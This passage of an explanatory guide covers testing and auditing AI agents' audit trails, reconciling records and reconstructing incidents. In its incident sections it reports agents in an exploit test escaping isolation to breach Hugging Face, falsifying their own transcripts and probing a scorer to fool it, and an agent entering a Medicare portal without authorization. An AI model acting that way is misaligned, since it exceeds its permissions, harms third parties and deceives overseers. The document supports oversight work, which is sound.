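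Another tester reported something similar on Microsoft's user forum. In *Copilot Studio Auditing*, sachinajjaplar (2026) wrote that the log recorded a change to an agent's authentication settings as a change to its icon. This is one user's report, and Microsoft has not confirmed it. If it is right, a search for the documented name would miss the entry, and a reviewer who found the entry would think the icon had changed.

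The status of the two events remains unclear. Datadog had not updated its post by 9 September 2026. Microsoft still listed both events in May 2026, but its label for the change to logging settings differed slightly from Datadog's. A customer whose alert matches only one of these labels could miss the event.

Customers can also lose records after Microsoft has logged them correctly. Graslie (2026) warns in *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* that Copilot's audit records silently stop reaching a customer's security tools if one subscription for exporting them is missing. A customer therefore has to run the test in its own account and search the system its reviewers use.

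The timing of these failures is a good reason to test often. A customer who tested only once a year, in mid-October, would have seen all four events and trusted the log until the following autumn, even though two of the events became unreliable within a month.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the shop performs 300 test actions and finds all 300 records. If the pipeline loses each record with probability *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. At a loss rate of 1 percent, that chance is about 5 percent, so the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the loss rate is about 1 percent. For *n* tests without a loss, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

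With a bound of 1 percent, the shop could still be losing up to 100 of its 10,000 records a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 tests without a loss. If one of the 300 records is missing, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent, but the shop should first find out why it is missing.

How low the bound needs to be depends on how the records are used. The PCAOB suggests that a financial auditor who relies heavily on a control might accept a failure rate of 5 percent or less. Fifty-nine tests without a failure rule out a rate above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. A 5 percent limit would be lax for refunds, since one in twenty could be missing from the trail.

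The calculation assumes that the pipeline loses each record independently and that test records are as likely to disappear as real ones. A tester who performs all 300 actions during a quiet period learns little about a queue that overflows at busy times, so the tests should cover both.

The tests also have to be spread over event types. If the 300 tests cover 12 types equally, each type gets 25 tests, and the upper bound for a single type is about 11 percent. One test is enough to find a type that the harness never records, but an intermittent fault like Datadog's takes more. If an event appears in the log half the time, the chance of missing the fault is 50 percent with one test and 3 percent with five.

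A program can run some of these tests continuously. Grafana Labs' *Audit data propagation latency and correctness using Loki Canary* describes a program that sends artificial lines to Loki, a widely used log store, and searches for them. A line sent straight to the store doesn't test the harness, so test events for an audit trail have to start earlier. dc-tec's *Audit canary missing* describes a better test for OpenBao, a program that stores passwords and keys. The test makes a real request to OpenBao, and an alert goes off if the resulting audit record doesn't reach the store. This checks that OpenBao writes the record, the collector reads it and the store keeps it.

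The shop could have its agent look up a test order every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If the pipeline loses 2 percent of records at random, the chance that at least one test record goes missing that day is 1 − 0.98^288, or 99.7 percent. With one test an hour, the chance is 38 percent.

However, the 288 lookups test only one type of event. If a formatting fault makes the store reject every record of a refusal, the lookup records will all still arrive and the test will not detect the fault. In the Copilot Studio case, a program that only created test agents would have reported a healthy log while four other events were missing. The shop should rotate its tests through all the event types it can safely trigger, and test the rest by hand.

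A late test record can look like a lost one. During one software update, Grafana Labs saw several test lines go missing from a live connection, but a second search found them all in the store. The alarm should therefore go off only if a second search also fails to find the record, and the operator should count late and lost records separately.

### Reconciling two sets of records

Unlike test events, which are only a sample, reconciliation can cover every real refund. The reviewer compares the harness's records with the payment service's and looks for refunds that appear in only one of them. Those that appear only in the payment service's records may lack an audit record, and those that appear only in the harness's may never have happened.

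The two lists must count the same thing. The reviewer picks a period, converts both lists to the same time zone and allows for refunds made near midnight at the start or end of the period. Both payment attempts for the kettle count as one refund because they have the same idempotency key. Each record may match only one record in the other list, because otherwise a single payment of $84 could account for two entries.

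Suppose the harness recorded 940 refunds in a month, the service's export lists 900, and 880 appear in both.

| | In the service's export | Not in the export |
|---|---|---|
| **In the harness's records** | 880 | 60 |
| **Not in the harness's records** | 20 | Unknown |

Together the lists contain 880 + 60 + 20 = 960 different refunds. Some refunds may be missing from both, and a method called capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals, estimates how many. The harness recorded 880 of the service's 900 refunds, or 97.8 percent. If its 940 refunds are the same share of all refunds, the total is 940 × 900/880, or about 961, which suggests that only about one refund is missing from both lists.

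The estimate is valid only if the two sources miss refunds independently. Suppose the shop sends both sets of records through the same forwarder, which failed one afternoon and lost both records of 40 more refunds. The three counts and the estimate of 961 would stay the same, although the true total would be about 1,001. The estimate is also too low if some refunds are harder for both sources to record, such as those that follow a timeout. The shop should treat 961 as a likely minimum and compare the total amount with a third source, such as its bank statement.

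Missed matches, by contrast, make the estimate too high. The 20 refunds found only at the service may also be among the harness's 60 unmatched entries, if the refund tool dropped their idempotency keys. In that case, 900 refunds would match, the two lists would contain 940 distinct refunds, and the estimate would be 940. The shop would have a linking failure but no missing audit records. Someone therefore has to examine the 80 unmatched entries before the total is used, starting with the 20 from the service, because money left the account and the harness has no matching record.

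Dai and colleagues measured how well two-way comparison works for programming agents. They kept an independent log of everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the programs the agent started and the files it changed. They finalized their matching rules before 84 new runs with another vendor's model. The comparison then found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, and the check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records.

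An earlier trial shows why they fixed the rules first. With only the exceptions they had named in advance, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After they read the records and added more exceptions, it flagged one. A shop that keeps adding exceptions until its report is clean may hide real losses, so it should write down the reason for each exception and test the revised rules on records from a new month.

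They also built a case in which both sources were wrong in the same way. A small program changed a failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's record, so the independent log of the model's traffic contained the same false result. The log of running programs exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, because it recorded the test program's exit code. For refunds, the payment service's own record provides a similar check, as long as the shop gets it directly from the service and not through the harness.

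The reconciliation program needs a test too, because a faulty one could report zero differences every day. Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with logs from the wrong runs, and their program flagged all 199. The shop can remove one refund from a copy of the harness's records and check that the next report lists the missing refund.

### Breaking the pipeline on purpose

Coverage tests only show whether records arrive when the pipeline is working, so the tester also needs fault tests to show whether anyone finds out when it isn't. The tester should try each fault on a copy of the system first, then on the real one at an agreed time and with a way to undo it.

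| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The collector stops | Stop the forwarding program for 20 minutes | An alarm about missing heartbeats within about three minutes |
| The disk fills | Give the buffer a small disk and fill it with dummy files | An alert and a pause in new refunds at 80 percent, while order lookups continue |
| A credential expires | Give the forwarder a certificate that lasts one hour | A warning before the hour is up, then an alarm by a route that doesn't need the certificate |
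| An identifier disappears | Remove the trace header from the refund tool's payment request | An alert that a payment belongs to no known run |
| Some records disappear | Make the forwarder drop one record in 50 | An alert about gaps in the sequence numbers |

To pass the test, an alert must reach someone who responds to it. An alert sent to an employee who has left the organization fails, even if the software worked. The tester records when the fault began, when the alarm went off and when a person responded. AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model*, a guide to the payment card standard, has the assessor confirm that a failure produces an alert and check how the organization documented it.

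To test recovery, the tester performs 20 known actions while the collector is stopped. After the collector restarts, all 20 records should reach the store, and each should appear only once in a search. The trail should also contain an entry for the outage.

The missing identifier is probably the hardest fault to detect, because every program keeps running, the heartbeats arrive, and no record is lost. The shop will notice only if it regularly searches for payments that have no run or approval attached. A team that has never tried this test may find it has no such search.

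The people who review the trail need testing too. Zhao proposes adding known violations to a set of complete records, then deleting fields, whole records or the independent log, and re-signing the shortened log. Assessors would review the damaged set and be scored on their verdicts. A good assessor finds the violations that the remaining evidence can prove and answers "undecidable" where the evidence can't settle the matter. Zhao has not yet run this test, so it isn't known how well assessors would do.

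### Pass criteria

The shop and its assessor should agree on what counts as a pass before the tests begin, because it is tempting to explain away a missing record after seeing the results. These thresholds are examples for the kettle shop.

| What the assessor checks | Pass | Owner of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Event types | Five tests of every type on the list each produce a record with all required fields | Lead developer of the harness |
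| Test events | One every five minutes for 30 days, with none lost and a known cause for every late one | Engineer on call for the log store |
| Reconciliation | Every refund at the payment service has exactly one match in the trail, or a written explanation within one working day | Head of the refunds team |
| Links | Every refund above $50 leads back to a customer's request and an approval | Lead developer of the harness |
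| Collector, disk and credentials | A person responds to each alarm within 15 minutes, and no record is lost after recovery | Engineer on call for the log store |
| Repeat tests | The shop has repeated the coverage tests after every change and at least once a month | Manager who approves software releases |

Each alarm needs one owner and a deputy, because a message to a shared mailbox is easy for everyone to ignore. The owner doesn't have to run the software. Tarleton State University, for example, leaves the configuration of automatic alerts to the staff who operate each system. The assessor can phone the person named in the table and ask what the last alarm was and how they responded.

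The assessor should be independent of the team that built the trail. The PCI Security Standards Council requires similar independence of penetration testers, who try to break into a system, and suggests that they also check whether logging works. Its guidance adds that finding nothing in a penetration test usually reflects badly on the tester. Likewise, an assessor whose coverage tests always pass should try rarer events and more awkward faults.

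The assessor should report a result for each row and each event type, since an average could hide a type that never reaches the store. If the payment service won't release its records, the assessor should mark the reconciliation row "undecided". The shop then has to get those records or find another independent source before it can claim that the trail contains every refund.

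## Reconstructing an incident from the trail

Months after the kettle refund, the shop's accountant finds $84 on the payment service's statement but no approval on file. An investigator has to work out what happened from whatever records exist. The order of the work matters because some evidence expires during the investigation.

### The procedure

1. **Preserve the records.** The investigator suspends automatic deletion and copies the records of the harness, gateway, payment service, mail server and central store, along with anything still in a buffer. The copies go somewhere that the people and agents under investigation can't write to. Other companies' retention periods keep running, so requests to them go out on the first day. Engineers who want to rebuild a damaged machine should copy its disk first.
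2. **Fix the time window.** It runs from the earliest event that could have caused the problem to the latest that could have followed from it, on one clock. The investigator writes it down, because "we found nothing else" applies only to the period searched.
3. **Find the first known effect.** This should be an event with evidence from outside the agent, such as the payment on the statement. An investigator who starts from the agent's own account may only confirm it.
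4. **Follow the identifiers backward to the authority.** The path leads from the payment to the tool call, the approval and the customer's request. At each step the investigator checks that the authority covered the action, as well as that a link exists.
5. **Follow them forward to other effects.** A cause that produced one bad refund may have produced more, so the investigator searches for other work by the same agent, password or software version.
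6. **Mark the gaps.** For each missing record, the investigator writes down which conclusions depended on it.

Steps 4 and 5 often turn up an event outside the window. The investigator then widens it and searches again.

### A refund with one record missing

The payment service's reference, PS-66120, leads to record 5181 in the harness's trail. That record cites approval 5176, but the store has no record 5176. The run's counter also jumps from 3 to 5, so the harness did write a fourth record.

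| Conclusion | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The customer received $84 once | Established | One refund for the order at the payment service, and a matching bank statement |
| The harness asked for approval of $84 | Established | Record 5175 |
| The harness treated record 5176 as an approval | Established | Record 5181 cites it |
| An employee approved $84 | Undecided | Only record 5176 held the decision, the amount and the employee's name |
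| The refund broke the approval rule | Undecided | The same record |
| The customer's email gave the right amount | Established | Record 5185 and the stored email |

The third and fourth rows differ because a faulty harness could have cited a refusal as if it were an approval.

A copy of the missing record may survive on the forwarder's disk, among the records that the store rejected, or in the database behind the approval screen. If the investigator finds one, they can check it by comparing its digest with the one in the next record of the hash chain. Without a copy, they may still be able to reconstruct the record by testing guesses against that digest. If they know every field except which of 12 employees answered, whether that person agreed, and in which second of a ten-minute period, there are 14,400 possible records, and a computer can test them all in about two seconds. This method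 fails if the record also contained something unpredictable, such as a random value or a signature.

The forward search helps explain the gap. If 30 refunds from the same 20 minutes refer to approvals that aren't in the store, a technical fault is likely. If only this approval is missing and the rest of its batch arrived, either the store rejected the record or someone removed it. The investigator should then check the store's error messages and find out who had permission to delete records.

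If the employee remembers approving the refund, the investigator can include that in the findings as a recollection, but it does not settle which of the two conclusions about the approval is correct.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents taking the test from the internet and from each other, but between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each reconstructed the attack from different records.

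While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. According to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and matched them with the company's own platform logs. These records showed in detail what the attacker had done but did not identify it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it didn't know which model was behind the attack.

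OpenAI had evidence of unusual behavior well before that. In its technical report, OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date | What staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there was internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | No response described |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
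| 5 July | An alert after an outage, and signs that someone had taken over an internal software store | They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked credentials; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
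| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again |

The two companies made the connection by comparing values, and neither could have made it from its own records alone. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, because it knew an attacker had taken them. It had also seen one of OpenAI's hostnames and the same outside account in its own investigation. These values served as correlation identifiers, although nobody had designed them for that purpose.

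Attribution took nine days from the first break-in on 11 July, and four from Hugging Face's disclosure. Starting from the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's responders needed about a day to make the attribution. OpenAI named its models publicly on 21 July, five days after the disclosure (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

Missing records explain little of this delay. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Responders had already found on 27 June that agents were using the software store as a message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time why this mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also claims that its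 current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. No outside investigator has confirmed this claim in the published reports.

### What the outside researchers could establish

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They worked mainly from about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the models' reasoning.

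To check the transcripts against the board, the team drew 100 of the board's messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts were missing small parts, often because the agent's environment had been reset, so the transcripts covered only a little over 90 percent of the activity. With a sample of 100, an estimate near 90 percent has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

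OpenAI picked the first batch of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so that batch would have been a poor basis for such an estimate. The researchers received the larger collection only on their third visit. OpenAI selected it by searching for any contact with the message board, so it also included agents that took no part in the attack.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate them. They warn that the resulting charts may contain small errors. A timestamp in every record would have made the estimates unnecessary.

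At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, were also false in places because an agent had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. The cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The reports may refer to different runs or different logs, but an outside reader can't tell which.

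Access to the models' reasoning changed an important finding about the agents' motive. Hugging Face, which mainly had records of their actions, inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI likewise describes agents that looked for solutions online. After reading the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and already believed there was no legitimate solution. The same actions fit both motives, so investigators could not have determined the motive from a log of actions alone.

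The researchers could therefore establish which models took part, roughly how many agents joined and what reasons they gave. They thought it unlikely that agents had deleted messages from the board, but couldn't rule it out. They did not examine how far the agents got into Hugging Face's systems or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded those questions. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

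According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. For the worst future incidents, METR wants outsiders to lead or review the investigation, with broader access that lets them run the models and analyze their training data.

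### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the access in a review of its models' past activity, begun after the attack on Hugging Face.

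Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian and OpenAI's account, gives enough dates to break the delay into stages.

| Period | Length | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to mid-August | About 58 days | OpenAI had records of the activity but had not found the access in them |
| Mid-August to 10 September | About 26 days | OpenAI had found the access but had not told the government |
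| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | Staff read the email the next day, and took four more days to notify the national cybersecurity agency |

Shortening the first of these periods required earlier review, and shortening the other two required a rule on who must tell whom and by when. More logging at OpenAI would not have shortened any of them. OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A preliminary report can be useful if it lists what is missing and which conclusions cannot be drawn as a result.

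Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. The published accounts don't establish whether the portal made no record of the access or made one that nobody read. The government would need better logging in the first case and better review of its logs in the second.

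OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. How strongly this supports the conclusion that no access occurred depends on whether the surviving records would have shown it. Officials also describe the portal as a standalone service for aggregate statistics, which is a second reason to believe that conclusion. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server, so investigators need that server's records too.

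They also had to search forward from the known access. OpenAI's models had visited three other Australian sites, run by a national health statistics agency, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles later said that these visits appeared normal and involved only public information.

### Finding the cause in a complete log

Even a complete log may not show which event caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can identify the cause from logs. Its Who&When dataset contains logs of failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each run, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The models' best accuracy was 53.5 percent for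 the agent and only 14.2 percent for the step. Newer models may do better, but an investigator would need to test them to know.

Incidents are hard to reconstruct partly because a log usually shows the order of events but not which earlier result each step relied on, as Nian and colleagues point out. Suppose a customer had paid $48, but the order lookup returned $84. The agent proposed refunding $84, and the employee approved it without checking the receipt. A correct lookup, a more careful agent or a more careful employee would have prevented the overpayment.

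Under the dataset's definition, the lookup is the cause because it came first. The shop may still hold the employee responsible, since its rules required that person to check the agent's work. The investigator should report the cause and the responsibility as separate findings. The harness can make the cause easier to find by adding a reference to the source of each important value. The refund's record would then show that the amount came from the lookup.

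If the shop has kept the exact model, instructions and tool replies, the investigator can test a suspected cause by running the task again on a copy that can't send real payments. A model may choose differently each time, so a single run proves little. If 20 runs with the wrong lookup all propose $84 and 20 with the right one all propose $48, the wrong lookup very probably caused the wrong proposal. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run such tests on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because they had no access to it.

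### When only the text survives

The logs may all be gone, leaving only text an agent wrote, such as a confirmation email in which it promised $94. In controlled experiments, Nian and colleagues could still recover part of the information about who was responsible.

One method, implicit execution tracing (Nian and others, 2026), uses the wording of a text to record which agent wrote each part. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, choosing each according to a set of probabilities. Every agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its probabilities, leaving a statistical pattern that someone without the key can't detect. An investigator with all the keys compares each stretch of text with every agent's pattern and looks for the points where the best match changes from one agent to another.

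In the settings evaluated, the method assigned tokens to agents with an accuracy of 0.818 to 0.867. With ag. identities removed, attribution at the level of whole agents reached only 21.51 to 24.45 percent, compared with 0 to 4.17 percent for the baseline methods. Investigators could use results that are wrong about three times in four to decide where to look first, but such results are too unreliable for assigning blame.

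The method has to be in place before the incident, since the pattern can't be added to an email after it is sent. The shop also needs control over how the model picks its tokens, which a company that rents a model may not have. It must keep the keys where they will survive if the logs are lost. A short email has few tokens to test, and rewriting would probably weaken the pattern. The method could help show whether agent A or agent B wrote "$94", but it can't show who made the payment, because a payment leaves no prose to examine.

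### The volume objection

People often object that nobody can read detailed trails, and for full transcripts they are right. Wijk and colleagues received 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. If the transcripts averaged only two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 65 years to read them all.

It is much weaker for consequential actions. The shop's agent makes about 30 refunds a day, so a reviewer who spends two minutes on each needs about an hour. Under a risk-based plan, the reviewer reads the record of every refund and approval, plus a random sample of order lookups. The sample matters because whoever ranks the risks may rank them wrongly. For example, a review limited to refunds above $50 would miss the two $42 refunds described earlier.

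An evidence graph makes each review shorter. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present a program that runs beside an agent and arranges its records around the claims a reviewer wants to check. It has three layers:

- **Trace records** are the preserved messages, tool calls and results. Ordinary code extracts them by fixed rules.
- **Evidence nodes** group related records, such as a command and its output. Files and other results have their own nodes.
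- **Workflow nodes** group evidence into phases, such as inspecting, carrying out and validating the work.

Labeled links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports" connect the nodes. In the kettle example, a reviewer could start from the agent's statement "I refunded $84 after approval", follow the "supports" links to the payment and the approval, and open the original records without reading the rest of the run.

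The layers deserve different amounts of trust. A language model chooses most of the groups and links, so these are an interpretation. If it links the statement to record 5175, which is only the request for approval, the graph will make an unsupported claim look supported. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original transcript and the logs of how the program built the graph, which help a reviewer tell the agent's mistakes from the program's. They demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions, one of data analysis and one of programming, which are too few to show how often its links are misleading.

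For very large incidents, investigators need models to do much of the reading. Hugging Face used them to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimates that this took hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to a model running on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

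Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in computing credits on automated reading. Their analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, often missed the most important findings, and made errors that the team didn't notice for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made the summaries too charitable. The researchers think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have read the material by hand in the time available.

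The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The team noticed no deliberate deception but doubts that it would have caught any. An investigator who has a choice should use a model from a different developer.

Other precautions take little effort. The investigator can require the model to cite a record number for every statement, use ordinary code to confirm that the quoted text is in that record, and personally read the records behind each finding in the final report. The investigator can also give the model the test with planted violations that Zhao proposes for assessors. If the model finds 18 of 20, its true detection rate could be from about 68 to 99 percent, and it may do worse on kinds of violations that nobody thought to plant.
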